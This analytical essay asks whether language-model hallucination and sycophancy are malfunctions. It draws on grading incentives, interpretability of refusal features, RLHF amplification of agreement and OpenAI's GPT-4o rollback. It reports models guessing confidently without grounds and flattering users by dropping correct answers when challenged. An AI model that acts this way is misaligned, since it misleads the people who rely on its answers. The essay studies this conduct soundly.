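Some errors are not caused by missing facts. A trigram model, an old type of language model, chooses each word using only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing "her mind" over "his mind". DeepSeek's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" has a similar explanation, because the model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE and K) and not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a comparable model from the same company, works through a problem in writing before it answers. It spells out the word and correctly counts one D, so the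 miscount was avoidable.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this.

Suppose a model has an answer that it is 20% confident is right. Under the usual right-or-wrong grading, the guess is worth

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points

on average, and abstaining is worth 0. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess is worth

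0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points

and abstaining is still worth 0. With that penalty, guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% confident.

To reward answers only above a confidence of t, a test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues want ordinary tests to state the threshold and the penalty in their instructions. (For t = 0.75, their text gives a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind.

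Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and may still grade "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

This is good evidence about the tests but weaker evidence about training. A score on a public test does not change a model's weights, and Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The scores could still matter if developers use similar right-or-wrong rewards in reinforcement learning, or if they train several models and release the one with the highest scores. Either practice would favor guessing, but how strongly depends on how much developers care about the scores, which Kalai and colleagues do not measure.

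Reinforcement learning can damage calibration. In OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it. In a December 2025 talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala blamed post-training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

Under such training, wrong guesses still earn nothing, but they survive because the model cannot make the lucky ones without them.

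### How often models guess and abstain

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show what each model would score per 100 questions under the two grading schemes.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
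| Points if a wrong answer costs 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini when only right answers count, but the ranking reverses if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.04 points. When it answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. With a 3-point penalty, either model would have scored higher by answering nothing.

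OpenAI built a model with about a third of o4-mini's errors and accuracy two percentage points lower. This suggests that most of o4-mini's wrong answers were avoidable in practice, meaning that people could have a similar product without them. It doesn't show that a change in reward reduced the errors, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

To settle that, someone would have to retrain a model with only one change, a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues recommend penalties but do not report such an experiment. They cite evidence that other changes to training affect hallucination. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has reduced some false claims, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. In a 2024 study by Gekhman and others, fine-tuning a model on new information at first lowered its rate of hallucination and later raised it. But neither result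 isolates the effect of rewarding guesses.

Models also add false statements when they have been given the facts. Xpert Scientific (2024), on a page updated in December 2025, repeats hallucination rates from the company Vectara for models that summarise a given passage. The rates were 10.8% for GPT-5.2 High, 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 19.2% for Grok 4.1's fast reasoning version. These figures are second-hand and cover a single task. If they are roughly right, gaps in the training text cannot fully explain hallucination, since the model could have summarised the passage without adding anything.

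### Must a language model hallucinate?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no language model can avoid hallucinating. They start with a function *f* that gives the one correct output for every possible input. A model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

The proof uses a method called diagonalisation. It starts with a numbered list of models, with each stage of each model's training as a separate entry, and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on. A computer could work out all these correct answers, yet every model on the list gets at least one of them wrong. More training doesn't help,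 because the later stages are on the list too.

One wrong answer might not matter much, so Xu and colleagues extend the proof. They define the correct answer to question 10, for example, as one that differs from those of models 0 to 10. Model 3 is then wrong about question 3 and every later question. Every model therefore hallucinates on infinitely many questions.

The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers so that the models fail. It does not show that the correct answers about birthdays or dissertations fit that definition. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophical paper on the causes of hallucination, similarly questions whether the proof explains ordinary cases, because models also hallucinate in tasks that do not involve self-reference.

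Xu and colleagues make a more practical argument about tasks that take too long. Listing every 30-character string of a's and b's means writing more than a billion strings. A model whose computing time grows too slowly with the length of the problem cannot complete such lists once they become long enough, but it could output a statement that it cannot complete them.

Kalai and colleagues reply to claims that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer questions such as what the chemical symbol for gold is or what 3 + 8 equals, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. In *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI*, a post on a university library's website, McKissock (2025) interprets their paper as showing that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, but the paper limits that conclusion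 to base models.

The two arguments treat "I don't know" differently. Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, it is a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. They later grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they limit their conclusion to "useful" models, which must eventually answer some question outside their training data. They also say their main theorem does not apply to models that draw on outside sources of knowledge, such as databases.

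In their reply, Kalai and colleagues assume that abstaining is not an error. That is reasonable, but abstaining is easy in their example because the system only has to check whether a question is in its database. A general assistant has to judge whether it knows enough to answer a question that nobody prepared for it, and it may judge wrongly. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. So the example shows that a system can avoid hallucination completely, but not that a system as versatile as ChatGPT can.

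Baker's exception for impossible tasks still excuses a model for failing to answer every question correctly, but not for failing to decline.

### A refusal switched off by familiarity

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, declines to answer. The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and traced how some strengthen or suppress others.

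The researchers found that, by default, certain features push the model towards replying that it doesn't have enough information to answer a question. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for familiar people and things suppresses this refusal, and the model answers. If it is about the unknown name Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses the refusal strongly enough, and the model declines. To check that these features caused the behaviour, the researchers activated the ones for known answers while asking about Batkin. The model then replied, quite consistently, that he plays chess.

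The same error can happen without any interference. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not name one with confidence. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model could not correctly name a paper of his. Suppressing the familiarity features strongly enough made the model decline the Karpathy question too.

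In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) had already found internal patterns in language models that indicate whether the model recognises a person or thing. In their experiments, strengthening these patterns could make a model refuse questions about people it recognised, or invent facts about people it did not recognise.

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* gives a further reason to distinguish recognition from knowledge. Google's small model Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked about it in Arabic. Manipulating the recognition features still affects the answer, even though the stored fact is wrong. The mechanism seems to respond to whether something is familiar rather than whether the model's information about it is true.

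All this evidence comes from small models, and Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation even for short prompts. The evidence shows one way hallucinations arise, and there may be many others.

### Can a part malfunction while the whole works?

When a model wrongly suppresses a refusal, Anthropic calls this a "misfire", which suggests that a part of the model has failed. A part can fail while the model as a whole does what training selected it to do. Many cars have two separate brake circuits so that the car can still stop if one leaks. The leaking circuit has malfunctioned, but the braking system as a whole has performed its function.

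It is less clear that the familiarity feature has malfunctioned. On Williams's account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to the job that people use the system for. The feature helps Claude answer questions by switching off the refusal when Claude knows the answer. In Karpathy's case it switched off the refusal when Claude did not know the answer, so it failed. But its function could also be to respond to familiar names, and then it worked, because Karpathy's name was familiar. The bacteria with magnets raise the same difficulty, because their magnets may be for pointing north or for leading them away from oxygen. Familiar names and known answers presumably went together in most of Claude's training, so the training record fits both descriptions.

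Training that rewards only right answers could even favour frequent misfires. If a wrong answer earns the same as a refusal, a model loses no reward by switching off the refusal too easily, and it sometimes gains some from a lucky guess. Selection can favour oversensitive alarms in prey animals for the same reason. If Claude's training had been like that, the feature could fail by the user's standard while doing what the training rewarded.

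Anthropic trains its models not to speculate when they lack an answer, with what it calls relative but imperfect success. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the prompt lacks the usual chat format, but it declines to answer when a user asks the question in a chat. Declining is therefore one of the behaviors that post-training selected for. When familiarity wrongly switches off the refusal, the model as a whole fails at that selected function, even if it still produces fluent text.

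A single misfire does not show that the feature is defective. Any mechanism that uses familiarity as a sign of knowledge will sometimes be wrong, just as a well-made missile sometimes misses. A comparable model that answers as many questions correctly but misfires less often would be better evidence of a defect.

### "A feature, not a bug"

*Communications of the ACM* reports that some researchers regard hallucinations as a bug to fix, while others accept or even embrace them as a feature. The second view appears in the title of Dumit and Roepstorff's *AI hallucinations are a feature of LLM design, not a bug* (*Nature*, 2025).

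One argument against calling hallucination a failure of function is that it is a fundamental part of how language models work. CASMI makes this argument after citing research for the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. But a fault can be both fundamental and inevitable. Brake pads inevitably wear down, and a car with worn-out pads is still unsafe. *Language Without Propositions* agrees that hallucination is fundamental but calls it a basic flaw in the architecture. It argues that models have no internal representation of propositions, the things that can be true or false, so truth cannot constrain what they generate. The familiarity features don't refute this, because a model can recognise a name without representing any particular claim about it as true.

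Another argument is that one mechanism produces both true and false statements. Karpathy made this point when he wrote, in a post that Willison (2023) quotes, that "in some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do". The circuit research partly supports him, because Claude's correct answer about Michael Jordan and its false one about Karpathy's paper both depended on familiarity features that suppressed a refusal.

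However, a mechanism shared by true and false outputs does not show that the false ones are successes. A program that adds where it should multiply carries out the same instruction whether it gets 2 × 2 right or 2 × 3 wrong, but it still fails to multiply.

If every output is a hallucination, the word also no longer distinguishes the invented dissertation title from the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, Šekrst (2026) considers the narrower proposal that a model hallucinates when the probabilities of its outputs differ significantly from those in its training data. By that definition, most outputs of a good model are not hallucinations. Šekrst objects that the proposal treats the training data as free of error. It also would not count a popular myth repeated from the training data as a hallucination, so it suits the function of predicting text better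 than that of answering questions.

The slogan is right that invention can be useful. The Decoder reports that Karpathy sees hallucinations as the models' great strength, and *Language Without Propositions* notes that the tendency can help with art and fiction. A novelist who asks for the title of an imaginary dissertation wants the model to make one up. But the model isn't presenting that title as fact, so it isn't hallucinating in the usual sense. The ability to invent is a feature for the novelist, but it doesn't follow that the model should use it when a librarian asks for a real title.

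### Verdicts for each function

In the table's example, a user asks a chatbot that has no web search for the title of an obscure dissertation. Neither "I don't know" nor an invented title gives her the real title, but only the invented title might be a malfunction. The function of giving accurate answers has two rows because whether a response counts as a malfunction depends on how training treated saying "I don't know".

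| Candidate function | "I don't know" | An invented title | Is the invented title a malfunction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Performs it badly, since a title usually comes next | Performs it imperfectly | No, because the training text gave too little to predict the right title |
| Giving answers that people approve of | May fail | Performs it unless someone checks | No |
| Giving accurate answers, where training gave no credit for abstaining | Does not perform it | Does not perform it | No, it is an unlucky guess of a kind that training favoured |
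| Giving accurate answers, where training also rewarded declining | Declines correctly | Fails to answer accurately or to decline | Yes, if the model could have detected its ignorance |
| Following the developer's specification | Performs it | Does not perform it | Yes, if the specification calls for admitting uncertainty |
| Answering factual questions for users | Does not perform it, but without fault | Does not perform it | Yes, if the product is on offer for such questions |
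| Doing an assistant's work well | Acceptable | Bad work | Doubtful, since bad work is not always a malfunction |

A model that lacks the dissertation's title can't be expected to supply it, so if it answers "I don't know", it fails to perform but does not malfunction. The missing information does not excuse the invented title in the same way, because the model could still have declined to answer. The malfunction is in the model's ability to limit its answers to what it has grounds for, not in its memory for dissertations.

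This verdict requires that the model had some way to detect its ignorance, and often it does. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answers are accurate. They also mention methods that detect hallucinations by asking related questions and looking for inconsistent answers, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek's model gave for Kalai. Detecting ignorance can be easier than gaining the missing knowledge. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that knows no Māori can say so, whereas a model that knows some must work out how confident to be.

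The verdicts in the two rows on accuracy differ because companies train their models differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku belongs in the row where training rewarded declining to answer. By contrast, o4-mini abstained on only 1% of hard questions, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that its training favoured guessing.

Where training did favour guessing, the model may have performed the function it was selected for and still have malfunctioned as a product. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as Kalai and colleagues report it, indicating uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. By that standard, o4-mini failed on many of the SimpleQA questions, whatever its training rewarded. The person who asks for a dissertation title has no reason to prefer a guess, because she is not taking part in a test where blanks score nothing.

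One invented title doesn't make the chatbot itself faulty, however. It is faulty if it invents most of the obscure titles that users ask for, while a similar model declines to answer.

It is least clear whether an error counts as a malfunction when the model cannot detect it. *Language Without Propositions* cites a finding that, in large collections of text, the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains appears more often than the correct claim. A model that learned the myth may state it confidently every time, with no low confidence or inconsistency to signal that it should abstain. A thermostat whose scale was printed five degrees too low at the factory cannot detect its error either, but the householder can still reasonably call it faulty. People who use a chatbot as a source of facts can make the same complaint about the myth, and the fault lies in the training data the developers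 gave the model.

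## Is sycophancy a failure of function?

Unlike an invented dissertation title, a false answer that agrees with the user can itself earn a high score. So the argument that the model is only doing what training selected it to do is stronger for sycophancy than for hallucination, provided that training rewards agreement.

### What raters prefer

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) asked models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as politics and philosophy. Before each question the user introduced himself, for instance as a 38-year-old PhD candidate in computer science at MIT. The models tended to give answers that matched the user's views. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Perez and colleagues presented this as a systematic bias that comes from RLHF.

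Sharma and colleagues then found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in conversations closer to ordinary use. When the user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. When the user suggested a wrong answer but added that she was really not sure, accuracy fell by as much as 27% (for Llama 2). The assistants also went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, such as John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath. The researchers used only poems that each assistant could attribute correctly when asked, so ignorance can't explain these mistakes.

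"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human ratings could be responsible for sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice when the others were equal. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of that choice, though not always the best. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

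### How a slight preference grows

Six points may not sound like much, but reinforcement learning magnifies small differences. Suppose a user is wrong about something. The reward model gives 1.0 to a true answer that disagrees with him and 1.2 to a false answer that agrees. Before reinforcement learning, the assistant agrees 20% of the time. If β, the weight on staying close to the starting model, is 0.1, ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/0.1):

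agree: 0.2 × e¹² ≈ 32,600

disagree: 0.8 × e¹⁰ ≈ 17,600

Dividing each number by their total gives the new probabilities. The assistant now agrees with the falsehood about 65% of the time, whereas before it would usually have told the user the truth.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general result. If the assistant starts by agreeing with probability p, training changes that probability by

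p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(score/β) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Because of the term p(1 − p), an assistant with a firm view changes less. With the same scores, one that starts by agreeing 1% of the time ends up agreeing only about 7% of the time.

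Optimising against a reward model can make agreement rarer even when agreeing answers win most comparisons, because the margins matter too. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing answers with the same frank one. Nine of them each win 55% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 5%. A reward model fitted to these choices gives the agreeing answers a lower average score than the frank one. Weak optimisation therefore makes agreement rarer, while strong optimisation makes it more common by favouring the nine answers that score slightly higher than the frank one.

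Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They took factual questions in which the user had endorsed a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on those where correction had.

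This may help to explain a mixed result in the earlier work. When Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the assistant repeated users' mistakes about poets less often, but it repeated them more often during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. If a reward model rewards agreement on some prompts and correction on others, the outcome will depend on the prompts and the method. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

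Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from the raters' preferences, not from a failure to model them. A reward model that scores agreement highly because raters like it is working correctly, just as a microphone is when it picks up a singer's wrong note. But if the assistant's function is to give accurate answers, it can still fail because every part of the training process worked and passed on the raters' preference for agreement.

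### Do users prefer it too?

Raters are usually paid to judge other people's conversations, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how people react to sycophantic advice about their own quarrels. In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel in which online commenters had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, followed by an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or did not. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

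In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. But it also made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live conversations, they rated their own rightness 25% higher than the other group did, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 10% lower.

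The experiments measured people's intentions after one session, not whether they later used the assistant again or reconciled with anyone. Still, they show that approval can be a poor measure of the quality of advice, even when nobody has made a factual mistake. An assistant selected for approval could come to give worse advice while its ratings rose.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem with a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had realized that the model was not behaving as OpenAI wanted. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

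In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to its second post, the update also included better use of memory and fresher data, along with the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model more sycophantic.

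The tests before launch missed the problem. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy before releasing models, and its standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI went ahead because the small number of users who had tried the update liked it.

The episode resembles an experiment that changes the reward to see whether the behaviour changes. The result is what we would expect if thumbs-up ratings favour agreement. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so we can't tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed. It does suggest that training had previously selected *against* sycophancy to some extent, since OpenAI believed that its main reward signal had been keeping sycophancy in check.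 An assistant's training can reward and penalise agreement at the same time, and changing the weights of the signals can change which effect is stronger.

OpenAI also wrote that desirable qualities, such as trying to be supportive, can have "unintended side effects". Avoidable flattery is a misfunction if the assistant otherwise does its job. The obvious comparison here is the previous version of GPT-4o, which did much the same work with less flattery and which OpenAI could restore for everyone within about a day.

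### Was agreement selected for, or did it come along with something else?

Training may reward agreement itself, or agreement may only accompany what training selects for, like the green colour of the small balls in Sober's toy. People are often right about what they tell a chatbot, so raters who want correct answers will often choose ones that agree with the user, even if they don't care about agreement.

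*From Preference Data to Personalization* looks for this in three datasets of human preferences. An AI grader scored how far each answer endorsed the user's claim, and separately judged whether the claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
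|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the preference for agreement is much weaker for these invalid claims than for valid factual ones. This fits the idea that raters favored agreement mostly because the agreeing answers were correct. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, shows the opposite pattern. In Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the user's moral claim was invalid.

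These figures also count against *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), which claims that sycophancy is a structural feature of preference training and not a fixable bug. It argues that a choice between two answers captures surface features such as agreement without capturing everything the rater values, so more preference data will never solve the problem. But how much raters reward agreement varies a lot with who they are and what the researchers ask them to do. Shapira and colleagues also show how to offset a known bias by subtracting points from answers that endorse a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.2 would keep the assistant agreeing 20% of the time. In practice, the penalty needs a reliable way to detect such answers, which is harder when the agreement is only implied.

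A rater who prefers an answer that agrees with a false claim may share the user's mistake rather than prefer agreement as such. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes training produce more sycophancy when the raters wrote the prompts themselves. The high figure for Chatbot Arena and the effect that OpenAI attributed to thumbs-up ratings both fit the conjecture, but neither is a controlled test of it.

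Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies, one that agreed convincingly with the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers were rating replies to a supposed user rather than to themselves, and they couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The false replies that won apparently did so by seeming right, since they weren't flattering the raters.

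The same study found that Claude 2's preference model scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence that the model favors agreement than it appears, because the bare correction gave no explanation, whereas the researchers had selected each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it higher, although for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

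A better test would keep the answer the same and change only what the user believes. Researchers could ask raters to judge the false claim that India was the largest producer of rice in 2020, once as a reply to a plain question and once as a reply to a user who has just said she thinks it was India. A rater's ignorance about rice would affect both judgements, so a higher score in the second case would show that the rater is rewarding agreement. Repeating the test with raters who know the right answer would show whether they reward agreement even when they know the claim is false. Developers could then remove only that extra reward and retrain the model to see how much it affects the finished model.

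The nearest existing experiment, reported in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI judge in place of human raters. Researchers had Claude write scoring guides for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each guide, and another with a guide that favoured the opposite value. Models trained to favour the original values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to favour the opposites. The rate was higher in the first group for all 20 values, and the gap grew during training.

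In that experiment, training did select for agreement because the guides explicitly rewarded it, although the researchers had asked only for guides to the values. But the effect was small, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce it. A neutral guide led to inappropriate agreement in 37.9% of cases, so most of the behaviour had another source.

So the answer varies by model. Some reward signals seem to select for agreement itself, while others seem to reinforce it only because it occurs alongside correct answers. The claim that a particular assistant is sycophantic because training selected for sycophancy requires evidence about that assistant's training.

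### What if the company wants engagement?

OpenAI called the flattery unintended, but another company might want it. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy if it keeps people coming back. If a company kept a flattering model for that reason, holding users' attention might be one of the model's selected functions, and an agreeable lie that brought users back would fulfill that function.

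As with the rigged taxi meter, the company's private aim does not determine what its customers may call a failure. Flattery may even work only while customers don't know about that aim. Praise for a business plan is pleasant partly because the user takes it for an honest assessment, and Cheng's participants trusted the sycophantic AI more. The company therefore relies on users thinking that the assistant has another function. It would struggle to say in public that the assistant is meant to tell people what they want to hear, especially when defending a lawsuit over an agreeable chatbot.

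This argument doesn't apply to a companion app that openly offers admiration, and it doesn't show that engagement is a bad aim in itself. A company can also bring people back by giving them good answers, and OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Someone who loses money on a business plan that a chatbot praised may not be a satisfied customer a year later, so flattery that serves the company's aim in the short term may defeat it in the long term.

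### When is agreement excessive?

All these verdicts assume that we can tell sycophancy from proper agreement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, a position paper from May 2026, proposes a test with three conditions, all of which a sycophantic response must meet:

1. The user gives a cue, by expressing a belief, preference, assumption or view of herself, openly or by implication.
2. The response moves towards the cue, for instance by endorsing the belief or by proceeding as if it were true.
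3. The movement makes the response worse as a guide to the truth, for instance by dropping a needed correction, overstating certainty or leaving out relevant alternatives.

GPT-4's change of answer about rice meets all three conditions, because an objection that gave no reasons led it to replace a correct answer with a false one. Suppose a woman says she feels like a failure after losing her job, and the assistant tells her that losing a job hurts. This reply meets the first two conditions but not the third. If the assistant adds that her employer was obviously to blame, although it knows nothing about him, the reply meets the third too.

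The third condition makes sycophancy bad by definition, because it requires that a sycophantic response fall below a standard of truth and evidence. That does not make sycophancy a malfunction, since someone who thinks the assistant's function is to win approval can accept that a response falls below this standard and still say that the assistant is working. The test identifies sycophantic behaviour, but deciding whether that behaviour is a failure of function requires an account of what the assistant is for.

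The condition is also hard to apply when what the user says is itself evidence, because the right response depends on probabilities that nobody knows in a real conversation. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure of an answer, and that users object to 60% of its wrong answers but only 20% of its right ones. The odds that it is wrong start at 1 to 4. An objection is three times as likely if the answer is wrong, so the odds become 3 to 4. The assistant should now be about 57% sure, which is a reason to sound less certain but not to change the answer. If it had started at 70%, it would now be only about 44% sure, and looking for another answer would be reasonable.

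No such excuse applies to GPT-4's answer about rice. The objection may have been a reason to doubt the answer "China", but it gave no evidence for "India".

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026) examines how much factual sycophancy comes from this kind of revision carried too far. The researchers added a false claim to questions that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic could answer correctly, and varied who made it. The models followed the claim more often when the prompt gave the claim's source a better record of accuracy. They also followed a user's unsupported claim more often than the same claim from a neutral third party.

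To test whether the models were trying to please the user, the researchers told them in some trials that the user would see the answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. In both cases, they said the score depended only on correctness. The user's false suggestion shifted the answers by about the same amount either way.

This is good evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on having the user as an audience, but weaker evidence about why training produced it. A waiter who learned to agree with customers because it earned him tips may go on agreeing with people at home, where nobody tips him. Likewise, raters' approval could have selected for a habit of deferring to users that persists even when nobody is there to approve.

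In a further experiment, the researchers found the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported sycophantic answers in two small open models, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, and their general abilities hardly changed. But the models also became less likely to accept corrections from credible sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of credible sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same as before.

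So some of the mechanism behind sycophancy seems to exist for a useful purpose. Power steering that swings the car into the next lane at a light touch has the right function but performs it badly. If sycophancy is an overreaction of this kind, a model that gives up a correct answer too easily is dysfunctional in the same way, even though none of its parts has the function of flattering users. This explanation covers agreement about facts, but the researchers found no consistent sign that the same mechanism makes models overpraise a user's work or support the user's side of a quarrel too strongly.

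### How sycophantic are current models?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* reports tests of 14 models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to elicit undue agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. It averaged 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. Placing a short profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate for every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

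Because the researchers designed the messages to invite sycophancy, these results don't estimate how often it happens in everyday use. An AI grader also decided what counted as inappropriate, though it agreed with human judges about 92% of the time. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* criticizes the studies it reviewed because none asked people whether they found the answers sycophantic. This matters most for the claim that models seek approval, since testing only whether a model agrees with people doesn't show whether they approve of its answers.

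The range suggests that much sycophancy is avoidable, but a model can also score low because it rarely changes its answers, even when it should. In the study of in-context updating, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, and in those cases the model's first answer had been wrong. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 therefore adopted fewer user suggestions partly because it was less likely to change its answers in general. To show that a sycophantic model misfunctions, one would need a comparable model that gives way less often to baseless objections but still accepts good corrections.

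### Verdicts for each function

The table covers a case in which an assistant gives a correct answer, then replaces it with a false one when the user objects without giving a reason. The last column compares the verdict on this case with the verdict on an invented dissertation title.

| Candidate function | The false answer | Is it a malfunction? | Compared with the invented title |
|---|---|---|---|
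| Predicting text | Performs it, if people in such conversations usually back down | No | Same verdict, but no missing fact is involved |
| Giving answers that people approve of | Performs it, where raters or users prefer agreement | No | A clearer success, since it may survive checking |
| Giving accurate answers | Does not perform it | Yes | A clearer failure, since the model had the right answer |
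| Following the developer's specification | Does not perform it | Yes, if the specification forbids flattery | Same verdict, under a different rule |
| Answering factual questions for users | Does not perform it | Yes, if the product is on offer for such questions | A clearer failure, for the same reason |
| Keeping users engaged | Performs it, at least for a while | No | An invented title gives nobody much reason to return |
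| Doing an assistant's work well | Bad work | Doubtful | Same verdict |

The choice of function matters more for sycophancy than for hallucination. When a model invents a title, it may have lacked the fact, and training that gave no credit for abstaining would have favoured such guesses. Neither explanation applies to a model that abandons a correct answer it gave a moment earlier. Abandoning that answer would lose points under a reward for accuracy alone, but training that rewarded approval may have selected for the false answer itself.

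Unlike the invented title, a sycophantic answer has one possible excuse, since the user's objection was some reason to reconsider. This excuse is stronger when the model was unsure or the user had relevant knowledge, and very weak when the model was confident and the user said only "Are you sure?"

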